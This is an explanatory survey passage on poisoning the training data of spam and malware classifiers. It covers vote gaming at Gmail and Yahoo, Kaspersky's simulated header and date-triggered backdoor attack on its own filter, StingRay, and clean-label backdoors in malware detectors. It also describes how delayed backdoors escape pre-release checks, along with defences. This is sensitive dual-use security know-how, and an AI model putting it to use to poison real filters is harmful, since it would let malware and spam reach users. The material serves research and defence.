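Webmail services such as Gmail and Yahoo Mail get many of their labels from their users, who click one button to report spam and another to move a wanted message out of the spam folder. Spammers can vote too, by opening accounts or taking over other people's, and they have done so on a large scale to get their own mail delivered. Attackers could also falsely report somebody else's mail as spam to get it blocked, but there is much less evidence of this in email.

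### What a click does

*The War Against Spam*, by Taylor, Fingal and Aberdeen of Google, described how Gmail used these clicks. Gmail counted how much spam and how much wanted mail came from each source, such as a domain or an internet address, and turned the counts into a reputation score. It immediately labelled mail from sources with very low scores as spam. A learning program also worked out new rules from the examples that the clicks had labelled. A vote could therefore push mail from the same sender, and messages of the same kind, towards either the inbox or the spam folder.

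Google still tells users, in *Options for managing spam messages*, that marking a message as spam trains Gmail to mark similar messages as spam, and that moving one back to the inbox trains it to treat similar messages as valid. Google's *Gmail spam and authentication*, updated in June 2026, gives the same advice about reporting spam. But Google's *Gmail marks valid email messages as spam* describes the "not spam" click more narrowly, as a way for Gmail to learn how to handle messages addressed to the person who clicked. A spammer would gain nothing from a vote that affected only the voter's own mailbox.

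Honest votes are scarce. Taylor and colleagues wrote that many users rarely or never reported spam, and that many hardly ever looked in their spam folders. Users who did vote marked only the filter's mistakes, so Google had to choose its own examples of correct verdicts from the unmarked mail. If fewer than half the recipients report a new kind of spam and the provider treats the unreported copies as wanted, most of that spam enters the training data mislabeled. Google used several rules of thumb to reduce this problem.

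Users cast fewer "not spam" votes than "spam" votes. In a sample from a large email provider, described in *Trusting Spam Reporters* (Zheleva, Kolcz and Getoor, 2009), users filed about 1.5 million "spam" reports a day and only 30,000 "not spam" reports. Adding 30,000 false "spam" reports a day would raise the "spam" total by 2%, while adding 30,000 false "not spam" reports would double the "not spam" total.

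### Four attempts on Gmail

Elie Bursztein, who worked on protecting Google's services from abuse, wrote in *Attacks against machine learning* (2018) that Google regularly saw some of the most advanced spammer groups try to exploit these votes by reporting huge amounts of spam as not spam. He counted at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

Bursztein called this model skewing, because spammers use false labels to try to shift the boundary between what the filter accepts and what it blocks. It is a false-negative attack in which spammers flip labels directly by casting the false votes themselves, whereas the pseudospam in Nelson's experiments needed an honest user to accept a bad message.

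Bursztein didn't say whether any of the four attempts worked or whether more spam reached people's inboxes. He also didn't say how many votes or accounts were involved, or how Google recognised the votes as malicious. His count covers only the attempts that Google noticed. The repeated attempts don't show whether the tactic worked, because spammers might have kept trying after either success or failure.

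Gmail combined a reputation system, two kinds of learned classifier and other techniques that Bursztein kept secret, so a spammer who skewed one part might still fail to get his mail through. But in the system that Taylor and colleagues described, the reputation scores and the learned rules both relied heavily on users' reports, so the same false votes could have influenced both.

### A million suspicious accounts at Yahoo

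Researchers had found false "not spam" votes at Yahoo Mail several years earlier. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of voting data and called the practice vote gaming. Spammers used bots (automated programs) to control large numbers of hijacked accounts. These accounts received spam and voted it "not spam" so that the sending addresses could stay in use longer.

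Spammers also tried to protect their sending addresses in other ways. *Mitigating spam using network-level features* (Ramachandran, 2011) also describes them looking up addresses on blocklists and sending spam from address space they had hijacked.

A false vote is hard to recognise on its own, because honest users also mark messages as "not spam" that other people consider spam. An account used only for voting may send no spam, so a detector of outgoing spam has little to find. Ramachandran and colleagues instead used clustering, which sorts accounts into groups that behave alike. A large group of supposedly unrelated accounts that vote in the same unusual way is more suspicious than any one of them.

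Their method identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false-positive rate of 0.17%. They found it nearly ten times as effective as existing clustering methods, which looked for hijacked accounts that sent spam.

If 0.17% is the share of innocent accounts that the method wrongly flags, a service with 10 million innocent accounts would wrongly flag 17,000 of them. Ignoring those users' votes would do them little harm, but locking them out of their mail would do a lot.

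The number of accounts shows that vote gaming was common at Yahoo, and it is much stronger evidence of scale than Bursztein's count of four attempts. It doesn't show how much more spam was delivered because of the votes.

### Complaints as a weapon

Bursztein used the term "feedback weaponization" for the opposite attack, in which people misuse a reporting system to make it treat good content as abusive. He said attackers did this to take down competitors, get revenge or cover their tracks.

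His examples came from outside email. In 2017, a group of users of the 4chan message board left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app in Apple's and Google's app stores to try to ruin its ranking. He also showed a black-market forum post about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. He gave no case of false complaints causing Gmail to block a legitimate sender.

A spammer earns money only if his mail arrives, so he needs false votes that clear his messages or protect his sending address. A rival or someone seeking revenge only needs the victim's mail to disappear.

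Zheleva and colleagues considered an attacker who reports every message as spam. The attacker would need many accounts that received legitimate mail, and the reports would harm other people only if they received the same messages. They concluded that a spammer would gain nothing except annoying the people who run the system. This argument is convincing for spammers, but it doesn't apply to a rival whose goal is to cause harm.

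They thought false complaints threatened newsletters and mailing lists more than personal letters. Their proposed system recognised spam by grouping nearly identical messages, and a stranger is very unlikely to receive, and report, a copy of a private letter. People also honestly disagree about whether bulk mail is spam, which makes malicious complaints about it harder to recognise.

This protection for personal mail is weaker when complaints count against the sender instead of the message. Complaints that lower the reputation of a company's whole domain could also affect a private email from one of its employees. This error would be broader than the one caused by the focused attack on SpamBayes.

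### Which voters should count?

Most providers wait for several reports before they act, according to Fastmail's *What if “This is spam” really isn't?*, so one mistaken report has little effect. But an attacker with many accounts can supply several reports. Bursztein therefore recommended preventing any small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large share of the training data. A provider can cap the number of examples it accepts from each user or give each further report from the same user less weight.

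A cap works well against a few very active accounts but less well against a million hijacked ones. If each of the 1.1 million accounts at Yahoo had voted once, they would have cast more votes than the "not spam" reports Zheleva and colleagues' sample contained in a month. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different data, but it shows why a provider also needs to judge whether its voters are honest.

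Zheleva and colleagues proposed to do this by giving each user a trust score $t$ between 0 and 1. The score rises when the user is among the first to report something that the trusted users as a group identify as spam. It falls when the user votes "not spam" on such a message:

$$t_{\text{new}} = t + \alpha(1-t) \quad\text{(after a correct report)}, \qquad t_{\text{new}} = t - \beta t \quad\text{(after a false one)}$$

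The system adds up the scores of the trusted users who reported a message and classifies it as spam if the total is above a threshold. With $\alpha = 0.1$, $\beta = 0.9$ and a trust threshold of 0.9, a new user needs at least 22 days of correct reports to become trusted, because the score can rise only once a day. A single false "not spam" vote reduces a score of 0.9 to 0.09, and the user needs another 21 days to recover.

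The researchers tested the formula on 1,000 simulated users, of whom 15% were malicious. The malicious users were more active and made up half of those reporting on any day. With the strict setting above, almost none of them became trusted, but 22% of the honest users also failed to become trusted. When trust was easy to gain and hard to lose ($\alpha = 0.5$, $\beta = 0.1$), all the honest users became trusted, but 14% of the trusted group was malicious.

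Patient attackers did better because they sent mostly correct reports to build up trust, but they still made up less than 20% of the trusted group as long as they held only a small share of all accounts. These results depend on assumptions about how attackers behave, made by researchers who expected real attackers to try other methods.

The trust score offers less protection against false complaints. Under the basic rule, users lose trust when they mark spam as wanted, but not when they mark wanted mail as spam. Zheleva and colleagues acknowledged that someone who reported everything as spam might never lose trust. They suggested also lowering the scores of users who report messages that the system's operators believe are legitimate.

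*SocialFilter* (2009) describes a system designed to handle both kinds of false report. It assigns low trust to reporters whose complaints disagree with those of other users. In a simulation where groups of spammers protected each other and filed false reports against legitimate users, SocialFilter still blocked spam and wrongly blocked very little legitimate mail. Ostra, an older system that could not recognise false reports, also blocked spam but blocked more legitimate mail.

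Making the system harder to mislead can also make it slower to recognise real spam. In Zheleva and colleagues' test on real reports, 34,803 trusted users reported 43.8% of the groups of similar spam messages that the provider's filter had missed. This result is for a system in which one trusted report is enough to classify a message as spam. When the researchers required more than one, which they considered more realistic, the share fell considerably.

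Giving less weight to "not spam" votes makes false votes less effective, but users also rely on these votes to correct false alarms. Honest "not spam" votes are so rare that a provider that discounts them heavily may keep blocking a legitimate sender even after its readers have marked its mail as "not spam".

### Checks before a new filter goes live

Some false votes will get past any limit on voters, so Bursztein also recommended checking what the filter has learned from them. A provider can run the new filter silently alongside the old one on the same mail and compare their verdicts, or test it on a small share of users or on past mail. If the new filter accepts a large category of messages that the old one blocked, engineers can investigate before releasing it to everyone.

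A difference between the old filter and the retrained one doesn't prove that anyone has poisoned the data, because retraining is supposed to change the filter. Spam may have changed since the last version, or the new filter may have corrected an old mistake. Someone still has to look at the messages that the two filters classify differently.

Bursztein's other check is a "golden dataset", a fixed collection of known attacks and normal messages that every new filter must classify correctly before release. The dataset is used to test the finished filter instead of each training message, but like the RONI defence for SpamBayes, it can reveal damage only to the kinds of mail it contains. Kaspersky later poisoned a copy of its own spam filter in a way that such checks did not reveal.

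### From complaint to penalty

Bursztein's main advice on false complaints was not to let reports lead directly to a penalty. A provider should first judge whether the reports are genuine and then combine them with other evidence. He also warned against assuming that whoever benefits from fake votes is responsible for them. Google had seen many cases where attackers promoted other people's legitimate content, either to hide their own activity or to get innocent users punished.

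Complaint rates still directly affect some senders. Google's *Postmaster Tools dashboards* show senders the percentage of their messages that recipients manually mark as spam. Google withholds help with delivery problems from bulk senders whose rate is above 0.3%.

Google's programme for US political committees applies the same limit over 14 days, according to Greenwood's *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* (2026). For a committee that sends a million messages in that time, the limit is 3,000 complaints. Google can suspend or remove a committee that exceeds it, as Horne reported, and the committee's mail then goes back through the normal filter. CaptainDNS's *Gmail verifies the sender, not the desire to receive those emails* lists the possible penalties as a seven-day suspension or permanent removal.

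False complaints would not by themselves get all the committee's mail blocked, because the committee loses only its special treatment. Google may also check whether complaints are genuine before it acts. But political mail would be hard to check, because many people will report it simply because they don't want it. A voter who is tired of fundraising appeals would click the same button as an opponent who wants to silence the committee. In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), a Democratic strategist predicted a flood of unwanted political spam, while Google's spokesman said the programme would connect people with emails they wanted.

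## Kaspersky's test on its own spam filter: cutting off one company's mail

A spam filter can learn something false about a sender even when all its training labels are correct. In 2021 Kaspersky tried to make one of its own filters hold back all mail from one company. The attack worked in simulation, and the usual quality measures showed almost nothing wrong. Kaspersky's research site, Securelist, published the results in *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?*, which Vulners, an online catalogue of security publications, dates to 20 December 2021.

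### A filter that sees only the headers

New kinds of spam often reach people's inboxes in the short time before a filter's maker updates it. *DeepQuarantine for Suspicious Mail* (Benkovich, Dedenok and Golubev, 2020) describes Kaspersky's solution, a neural network that picks out suspicious messages the other filters have passed. The mail system holds these messages for a while, then scans them again with updated filters.

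DeepQuarantine runs on Kaspersky's servers. The customer's software sends it only some of the technical headers that mail programs add to each email, not the text. DeepQuarantine uses the message's identifier, the order of the headers and the name of the sending program. Spammers often write their own mailing programs, which imitate ordinary ones imperfectly, so a forged bank email can read just like a real one but have a badly formed identifier.

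Benkovich and colleagues trained the network on 120 million messages and tested it on 40 million later ones, about 40% of them spam. At the threshold they chose, its precision was 99.8% and its recall 82.3%. By those figures, it caught about 13.2 million spam messages and held back about 26,000 legitimate ones, or roughly one in 900.

A false alarm of this kind usually delays the message. Kaspersky's *Configuring Anti-Spam Quarantine settings* describes a temporary quarantine with a maximum duration, after which the recipient gets the message. The default is 50 minutes, according to a Kaspersky support note. According to a note for another product, Kaspersky automatically releases any message that a second scan doesn't identify as spam. None of these pages mentions DeepQuarantine by name, but they describe the same delay and second scan.

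### Right about the spam, wrong about the company

Kaspersky's team imagined an attacker who wants all mail from a rival of his employer to be quarantined. He can't alter the rival's messages. He also can't experiment on DeepQuarantine directly, because it is only one part of a larger system, but he can influence the data it learns from.

Kaspersky generates the training data automatically. Its wider spam system scans a message and produces a verdict. If the customer has agreed to share data, the system sends the message's headers and the verdict to Kaspersky, which uses the verdict as the label. The wider system can base its verdict on the message's text and links, but DeepQuarantine gets only the headers and the label.

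In the scenario, the attacker sends Kaspersky's customers obvious spam with headers that resemble the rival's. The wider system correctly labels it as spam, but only the headers and the label enter the training set, without the advertising or phishing links that led to the label. If enough of these examples arrive, DeepQuarantine learns that such headers are a sign of spam.

Autograph also labelled items using one kind of evidence and built its rules from another. The focused attack on SpamBayes also relied on correctly labelled spam, but the attacker had to guess the words of one future email. The attack Kaspersky tested could affect all of a company's mail, because the headers look much the same on every message the company sends.

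### From five million messages to a hundred thousand

The team simulated the attack without sending spam, by adding imitation headers marked as spam to clean training and test data, in several amounts up to 10% of each set. Securelist's article lists the amounts as "0.1, 1.5 and 10%", but the article also gives 1% and 5% in its results, so the team probably used 0.1%, 1%, 5% and 10%. The test data contained the same share of imitations as the training data because Kaspersky draws both from the same stream of mail, so a real attack would contaminate both.

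For each amount, the team trained a model, measured its precision and recall, and then checked how strongly the model's output favored quarantining real emails from the chosen company.

In the first experiment, a plain shift, the imitations resembled the company's usual mail. When about 5% of the training set was poisoned, the model became very likely to quarantine the company's real emails. In a training set of 100 million messages, that would be 5 million spam emails, which Securelist said its monitoring systems would probably notice.

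Precision and recall hardly changed. The imitations in the test data were labeled "spam", so a poisoned model's decisions to flag them counted as correct. The company's real mail was also too small a share of the total to affect either measure much, like the single blocked program in the earlier example of a million files.

In the second experiment, the team used a backdoor tied to a date. Some mail programs record the sending time in the technical headers, and the imitations carried the date on which Kaspersky would release the new model. An attacker normally has to put a backdoor's mark on the items he wants misjudged, which he couldn't do with a rival's mail. He doesn't have to add a date, because real messages sent that day already carry it.

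This time, poisoning 0.1% of the training set was enough to shift the model towards quarantining the company's mail. That is 100,000 messages in a set of 100 million, a fiftieth of what the plain shift needed. Precision and recall again looked normal.

One likely reason is that ordinary training mail contains nothing from a future date, so no legitimate examples contradict the attacker's examples. The rare names in the SpamBayes attack worked in much the same way. But the team's analysis only partly supports this explanation. To see what the model relied on, the team hid one part of the headers at a time and measured how much the score changed. At 0.1% poisoning, the model relied on part of the domain name, the mail program and the order of the headers. The date became the main factor only at 1%.

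At that level the filter also held back more mail from other companies whose identifiers began with a date, so the attack was less narrow than intended and more senders would have had reason to complain. With still more poisoning, the model relied on the date and the domain together.

### An effect that hasn't started yet

An outsider is unlikely to know when Kaspersky will release a model, so in the third experiment the team used a date one year after the release. The new model treated the company's current mail normally, and nothing in the tests showed that the training data were poisoned.

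Before releasing a retrained filter, its maker can compare it with the old one on the same mail or try it on a small group of customers. Both checks use mail that exists now. If the two filters differ only in how they treat mail from one day next year, they'll classify every message in the comparison the same way. Testing more messages wouldn't help, because none of them would carry that date either. Chung and Mok's rules against future-dated web addresses had passed a check on stored traffic for the same reason.

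The delay is also a problem for the attacker. Kaspersky often retrains its models, as Benkovich explained in Kaspersky's *How to keep a business safe from attacks through AI’s machine-learning* (2022). A model released today might not be in use a year later, and its replacement would have the backdoor only if it was also trained on the poisoned data. Securelist doesn't describe any test on mail from the later date. The third experiment therefore shows that delayed poisoning can get past the checks, but the damage it would eventually do is inferred from the second experiment.

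### Measuring how far the scores have moved

Kaspersky's team wanted a check that would reveal what precision and recall had missed. The team preferred to compare each new model with the previous one rather than use a fixed test set like Bursztein's "golden dataset", which it doubted would stay useful for long as mail changed.

Standard statistical tests for comparing two sets of scores were too sensitive. With so much data, they found statistically significant differences even between two models trained on clean mail. Smaller samples avoided this but often contained none of the targeted company's messages. If a company sends one in every 100,000 messages, for example, a random sample of 10,000 has about a 90% chance of containing none of that company's messages.

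The team then turned to the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one distribution has to move to become another. It compared the scores that the old and new models gave to legitimate mail. In the simplest version, let $F_{\text{old}}(x)$ and $F_{\text{new}}(x)$ be the shares of legitimate messages that the two models score at $x$ or below. The distance is then

$$W = \int_0^1 \big|F_{\text{old}}(x) - F_{\text{new}}(x)\big|\,dx$$

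Suppose the old model gives each of 1,000 legitimate messages a score of 0.05. The new model gives the same score to 990 of them but gives 0.95 to the ten from one company. Those ten scores have each changed by 0.90, so the distance between the models is 10 × 0.90/1,000, or 0.009. If ordinary retraining had instead raised every score by 0.002, the distance would be 0.002. The attack stands out because it changes a few scores by a large amount.

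Ordinary retraining always changes the scores a little. To find out how much change was normal, the team repeatedly sampled the scores of models trained on clean data from different periods and measured the distances between them. A new model failed the check if its distance from the old one was too large for normal variation to explain.

The check passed the clean models and caught the plain shift and the backdoor set for the release date. It missed the delayed backdoor, which had not yet changed any scores. For delayed attacks, Securelist recommended searching the training data in detail for possible backdoor marks and testing how well the model resists them, but did not report trying either.

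The check's successful results may not apply to a small company. If only one of the 1,000 messages in the example came from the target, the distance would be 0.0009, less than the 0.002 from ordinary retraining. Securelist acknowledged that a real company's mail would probably cause a barely noticeable bump in the scores, but it didn't give the chosen company's share of legitimate mail.

### How close this came to a real attack

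Kaspersky's team had inside knowledge. Securelist wrote that a successful attacker must know which features the model uses and how the company generates its training data, and it advised extreme care in disclosing such details. But Benkovich and colleagues had already published the features in their paper nearly two years earlier, and the Securelist article explained where the labels came from, so an outsider would now have less to discover than Securelist's warning suggests.

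Getting the data into the training set would be harder. The team added its imitations directly, already labelled. A real attacker's spam would have to reach customers who share data with Kaspersky and get past any limit on how much data one source can contribute, and the wider system would have to label it as spam. An attacker would probably have to send more than the 100,000 messages that must end up in the training set.

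The effect on the victim is also uncertain. Securelist wrote that a biased model could cut off correspondence between the company and Kaspersky's customers. But with the default settings, quarantined mail would arrive up to 50 minutes late unless the second scan classified it as spam, and the experiments didn't cover that scan. A delay could still do damage, for instance if a contractor's bid were due within the hour, but much less than losing the mail.

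*SpamDam* (2024) found a similar effect in text messages. The researchers poisoned a detector trained on spam that people had reported on social networks, so that it would flag harmless messages mentioning a chosen brand. With 1% poisoning, it flagged up to 54% of those messages, while its overall accuracy fell by less than two percentage points. The attack also worked when the added messages were real spam, as in Kaspersky's scenario, although the researchers used tweets instead of harmless text messages.

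Kaspersky's staff gave different impressions of how much skill such attacks take. Securelist concluded that attackers don't need to be data scientists. In the 2022 article, Alexey Antonov, the company's lead data scientist, said that attacks on machine learning require highly skilled data scientists and weren't yet happening on a large scale. He was speaking about such attacks in general, and his team had worked on disguising malware, a different task from imitating a company's headers. Neither article mentions a real attempt to poison DeepQuarantine.

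## Malware detectors taught to pass malware, 2018 to 2026

Kaspersky's team tried to get harmless mail held back, but a malware author usually wants the detector to miss his malware, because blocked malware earns him nothing. Between 2018 and 2026, researchers tested several ways of training a detector to miss malware. These attacks differ mainly in how much access they need. Some require the attacker to change labels in the training set, while others only require him to submit files to a service anyone can use.

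### Rewriting the labels

The crudest method is to change the labels of the training examples. In *New data poison attacks on machine learning classifiers for mobile exfiltration*, Ramirez, Yoon and colleagues (2021) tried this on detectors for Android apps that secretly send data off the phone. The detectors judged an app by its system calls, the requests a program makes to the operating system. One attack flipped labels at random in both directions, and another changed them only from malicious to harmless.

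The table shows the effect on one of their detectors, a decision tree. The error rates are calculated from the paper's published scores.

| Poisoning level | Random flips: false alarms | Random flips: misses | Malicious to harmless only: false alarms | Malicious to harmless only: misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| 50% | 22% | 22% | 1% | 36% |
| 75% | 34% | 33% | 1% | 52% |
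| 100% | 43% | 43% | 1% | 70% |

Flipping labels at random raised misses and false alarms about equally. Flipping only malicious labels to harmless raised misses but left false alarms unchanged, because it didn't train the detector on harmless apps mislabeled as malicious.

The calculation assumes that "positive" in the paper's results means harmless, the reverse of the usual convention. Under the usual convention, the scores would show false alarms rising, which would contradict the paper's description of the attack. The poisoning levels are also hard to interpret. A detector trained with every label reversed should misclassify almost every app, yet after the random attack at "100%" the decision tree still classified 57% of apps correctly.

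Aryal, Gupta and Abdelsalam (2023), in *Analysis of Label-Flip Poisoning Attack on Machine Learning Based Malware Detector*, flipped 10% and then 20% of the labels in both classes and retrained eight detectors for Windows malware. The most accurate one, which compares each file with its nearest neighbours in the training data, fell from 97.4% accuracy to 86.6% and then 82.2%. Several of the others had done badly on new files before the poisoning, and two of them did better with 20% of labels flipped than with 10%. The study shows that random flips do harm, but these results make it an unreliable measure of how much.

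Few attackers could do any of this. Aryal and colleagues thought it unlikely, in most settings, that an attacker would get access to the training data. The labels are in the detector maker's systems, so someone who could rewrite a tenth of them would already have broken in. Ramirez and colleagues added that most existing defences can recognise flipped labels as outliers and reject them fairly easily. Any test on files with trustworthy labels would also reveal that the detector misses a third of malware.

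### StingRay and what an attacker knows

*When Does Machine Learning FAIL?* (Suciu, Mărginean and colleagues, 2018) presents StingRay, an attack for someone who can add files to a detector's training set but can't choose their labels. The detector maker's engineers or a group of antivirus engines label the files. The attacker aims to make the detector misjudge one chosen program while still working normally on everything else.

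StingRay poisons a detector's training data with harmless programs that share some features with the chosen malware. An honest labeller should label these programs harmless, so the detector learns that those features often occur in harmless programs. With enough such examples, it passes the malware too.

Suciu and colleagues thought that earlier studies had often given the attacker unrealistic knowledge or left his limits unstated. Their FAIL model describes an attacker by four things:

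- **Features:** which properties of a file he knows the detector examines.
- **Algorithm:** how much he knows about the detector's learning method.
- **Instances:** which of the training examples he has.
- **Leverage:** which features he can change.

The researchers tested StingRay on a rebuilt copy of Drebin, an Android malware detector. Its dataset contained 123,453 apps, 5,560 of them malicious. They ran 1,717 attacks, each meant to make the detector miss one malicious app that it caught before poisoning. Each attack could use up to 425 poisoned apps, about 0.5% of the training set.

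When the attacker had full knowledge of the detector, half the attacks succeeded, using 77 poisoned apps on average, or about 0.1% of the training data. Most of the failed attacks reached the limit of 425 poisoned apps. Suciu and colleagues found only small side effects, with the poisoned detectors keeping 99% of their original F1 score, which combines precision and recall into one number.

Attackers who knew less got much worse results. They had to build their own imitation of the detector, test each attack on it and launch only those that seemed to work.

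| Limit on the attacker | Attacks that worked on his imitation | Attacks that worked on the real detector |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 50% |
| Knows 20% of the features | 79% | 3% |
| Knows 60% of the features | 77% | 12% |
| Uses a different learning method | 42% | 33% |
| Has a tenth of the training examples | 69% | 27% |
| Can change about 40% of the features | 32% | 32% |

An attacker who knew a fifth of the features would have expected nearly four in five attacks to succeed, but almost all of them would have failed. The real detector could still recognise the malware by features missing from the attacker's imitation of it. Suciu and colleagues concluded that keeping some features secret was the most promising defence for this kind of detector, and noted that security companies often do this. Keeping the learning method secret helped much less.

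The attack also depends on labellers calling the poisoned apps harmless. To test this, the researchers built 19,632 such apps and submitted them to VirusTotal. VirusTotal labelled 7,785 of them malicious, probably because antivirus products had started detecting the underlying apps after Drebin's labels were assigned, and the researchers set these aside. VirusTotal rated 89% of the remaining 11,847 as harmless.

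Defences that examine training examples one at a time corrected few attacks. RONI, the Berkeley group's defence for SpamBayes, corrected none of the 97 successful attacks on which it finished running. A version that was also given the app the detector had misjudged corrected 15%. Defenders would rarely have that information, because they would first have to discover that the malware had got through.

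Suciu and colleagues pointed out that an attacker could use the same approach to get a competitor's harmless app blocked. They tested only misses on Drebin because they thought attackers would probably be more interested in those, so their results don't show which error is easier to cause.

### Backdoors with correct labels

Unlike a StingRay attack, which the attacker must repeat for each malware program, a backdoor can be reused because the detector learns to pass any malware that carries the attacker's mark. Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020), in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers*, tested backdoors that worked without any wrong labels in the training data.

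In the researchers' scenario, the attacker submits harmless programs containing the mark to a public scanning service. The antivirus engines there correctly label them harmless, and security companies use the labeled programs as training data.

The mark is a combination of values for several features that the detector examines. It works best when few other training files share it, probably for the same reason that a future date worked well in Kaspersky's experiment.

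The main tests used EMBER, a public collection of data on Windows programs, with 600,000 labelled training files. Severi and colleagues first assumed an attacker who had full knowledge of the detector and could change any feature. With 6,000 poisoned files, 1% of the training set, the share of test malware caught by a decision-tree detector fell from 100% to less than 3% once that malware carried the mark. Accuracy on ordinary files fell by less than 0.1%, and the false-positive rate rose by less than 0.1 percentage points.

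Careless changes break real programs, and the researchers' tool could reliably set only 17 of EMBER's 2,351 features in Windows programs while keeping them working. An attacker who was limited to those features and used a different kind of detector as a guide did worse, and the detectors still caught about 55% of marked malware. The weakest attacker they tried also had only a fifth of the training data and used a less conspicuous mark. Poisoning 1% of the training data then reduced detection of marked malware by about 11%, and poisoning 4% reduced it by 40%.

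Even a mark limited to those 17 features didn't work on every program. In a test on 100 harmless and 100 malicious files, some files were too large to mark, and some of the malware stopped working once marked. An attacker could have used about 75% of the harmless files but only 47% of the malicious ones. That would hardly stop an attacker who can choose from thousands of harmless programs to submit, but it matters if he wants to protect one particular piece of malware.

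Severi and colleagues then tried to filter out the poison. An anomaly detector, which looks for files unlike the rest, found all 6,000 poisoned files when the mark was an unusual combination. It also discarded 11,000 to 15,000 genuine harmless files, out of about 300,000. When the attacker built the mark from a combination that many harmless programs already had, the detector found only about 200 of the 6,000.

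That inconspicuous mark was also much weaker. Under the 17-feature limit, the poisoned detectors still caught 83% to 85% of the malware that carried it, even with no filter. In 2020, an attacker whose altered Windows programs still had to work could make a backdoor strong or well hidden, but the researchers hadn't found a way to do both.

### Why these attackers leave everything else alone

Both StingRay and these backdoors aim to change as few other verdicts as possible. One reason is that the maker tests a new detector before release and can withdraw it afterwards, so an attacker who makes it noticeably worse may see it replaced before he has used it. False alarms are especially risky for the attacker because customers complain about them, and Severi and colleagues expected any increase to raise suspicion at a security company. Suciu and colleagues argued that errors of any kind reduce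 trust in the detector, and that an attack achieves less if nobody trusts the detector.

The attacker also gains nothing when other people's malware gets through, and every extra miss is another infection that an analyst might trace back to the detector and its training data. Attacking a narrow target can also take very few files, with StingRay using an average of 77.

An ordinary backdoor only partly meets this aim, because it lets through anyone's malware that carries the mark. If other criminals started using the mark, the detector's maker would have more chances to notice. *Jigsaw Puzzle*, a 2023 paper by Yang, Chen and colleagues, proposed a selective backdoor designed to protect only the attacker's own malware. In *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors* (2026), Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues list it among the attacks that extended Severi and colleagues' work, and say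 that an attacker could put its mark on a real program.

The detectors in these older experiments are now out of date. One 2026 study, described below, tested two generations of EMBER detector on the same unaltered malware. The 2018 version recognised 42% of it and the 2024 version nearly 98%. The older success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well the same attacks would work now.

### Detectors that keep learning

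In May 2026, two studies from the Czech Technical University in Prague examined what happens when altered malware enters the training data labelled as harmless. Both assume that an automatic labeller, not the attacker, applies the wrong label.

Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz (2026), in *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines*, simulated a company that regularly adds newly submitted files to its training set. They used a program to alter malware in ways meant to make it look more harmless without breaking it, then added the altered files to the training data, labelled as harmless. The most lightly altered files did the most damage, although they made up less than 3% of the training data.

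| | Before | After the lightest changes |
|---|---|---|
| Malware caught | 94.7% | 86.0% |
| False alarms | 3.2% | 0.9% |
| Threshold | 0.60 | 0.79 |

The detector now missed 140 of every 1,000 malicious files, up from 53. Yet it was as good as before at giving malicious files higher scores than harmless ones. The usual measure of that ability, where 1 is perfect, stayed at 0.992.

The higher threshold therefore explains most of the loss. The researchers had set it to keep false alarms low, and when the detector correctly flags malware that was mislabelled as harmless, the result counts as a false alarm. These apparent false alarms probably raised the threshold, which let ordinary malware with middling scores through. Misses also replaced false alarms in the earlier example of a fixed false-positive rate, but there the false alarms were real.

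This attack weakened the detector against malware in general rather than protecting one particular program. It would be easier to discover than a backdoor, because a test on correctly labelled files would show the drop in recall. A company that looked only at complaints might think the detector had improved, since it blocked fewer harmless programs.

When Dolejš and colleagues gave the altered files their correct labels, performance remained stable. They therefore proposed filtering files before training, using three small detectors that examine a file's structure, its text and libraries, and the distribution of its bytes. A file enters the training set only if all three agree on it.

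The filter stopped 95.6% of the most heavily altered malware. The detector that examines structure caught 94.2% on its own, so the other two added little for these files. The researchers wrote that the lightly altered files, which had done the most damage, were also easy to detect by their structure, but gave no separate detection rate for them. They didn't report how well the main detector worked after training on the files the filter let through.

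The filter accepted only 84.5% of clean files. A company that received a million clean files would have to leave 155,000 of them out of training or send them to analysts. If the rejected files are mostly unusual new programs, a detector trained without them might make more mistakes on such programs later. The tests used a reduced set of 12,500 files and a single round of poisoning, while companies retrain repeatedly.

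### How many labels have to be wrong?

In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) used five existing programs to alter tens of thousands of malware files so that detectors would be less likely to recognise them. They added some of the altered files to a detector's training data, labelled some of those as harmless and retrained the detector. They varied both the amount of poison and the share of wrong labels, producing 99 detectors for each of two malware collections.

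In the collection sorted by malware family, 26.1% of the altered malware got past the detector before any poisoning, and 92.8% got past when altered files with wrong labels made up 0.5% of the training data. The F1 score on ordinary files was 0.996 in both cases. The standard test contained none of the altered malware, so it couldn't show that the detector now missed most of it.

A detector trained on altered files correctly labelled as malicious instead recognised more of them than before. In the family collection, adding altered files still helped when 10% of them were mislabelled, but did harm when 20% were. In a more varied collection sorted by type of malware, adding them still helped with 20% mislabelled, and in some cases with 30%.

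The figure of 92.8% is an upper estimate because it assumes that labellers get every altered file wrong. The researchers assigned the wrong labels themselves. When they submitted their altered files to VirusTotal, some antivirus engines were easy to fool, but most of the ten leading products still recognised most of the files. The assumption would be much closer to reality for a company that relied on weak engines than for one that relied on the best.

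The starting point of 26.1% may also be too favourable to the detector. Košťál and Jureček believe the detector had overfitted, learning the peculiarities of a few malware families instead of general signs of malware. It caught only 27.5% of the malware in the other collection. The detector trained on the more varied collection missed 72.9% of altered files even without poisoning, so the attacker had less to gain.

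### A strong backdoor or a hidden one

In October 2026, Utomo and colleagues returned to backdoors with correct labels and measured both how often marked malware got through and how much of the poison a filter could find. They compared eight ways of designing the mark, each with 1% of the training data poisoned. Their main filter was the same type of anomaly detector that Severi and colleagues had used.

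The table gives results for four of the designs, on training data from 2018 and from 2024.

| Design of the mark | 2018 data: malware passed | 2018 data: poison found | 2024 data: malware passed | 2024 data: poison found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest | 99% | nearly 100% | 99% | 100% |
| Quieter, version A | 79% | 1% | 99% | 10% |
| Quieter, version B | 94% | 6% | 93% | 29% |
| Severi and colleagues' inconspicuous mark | 87% | 0% | 72% | 3% |

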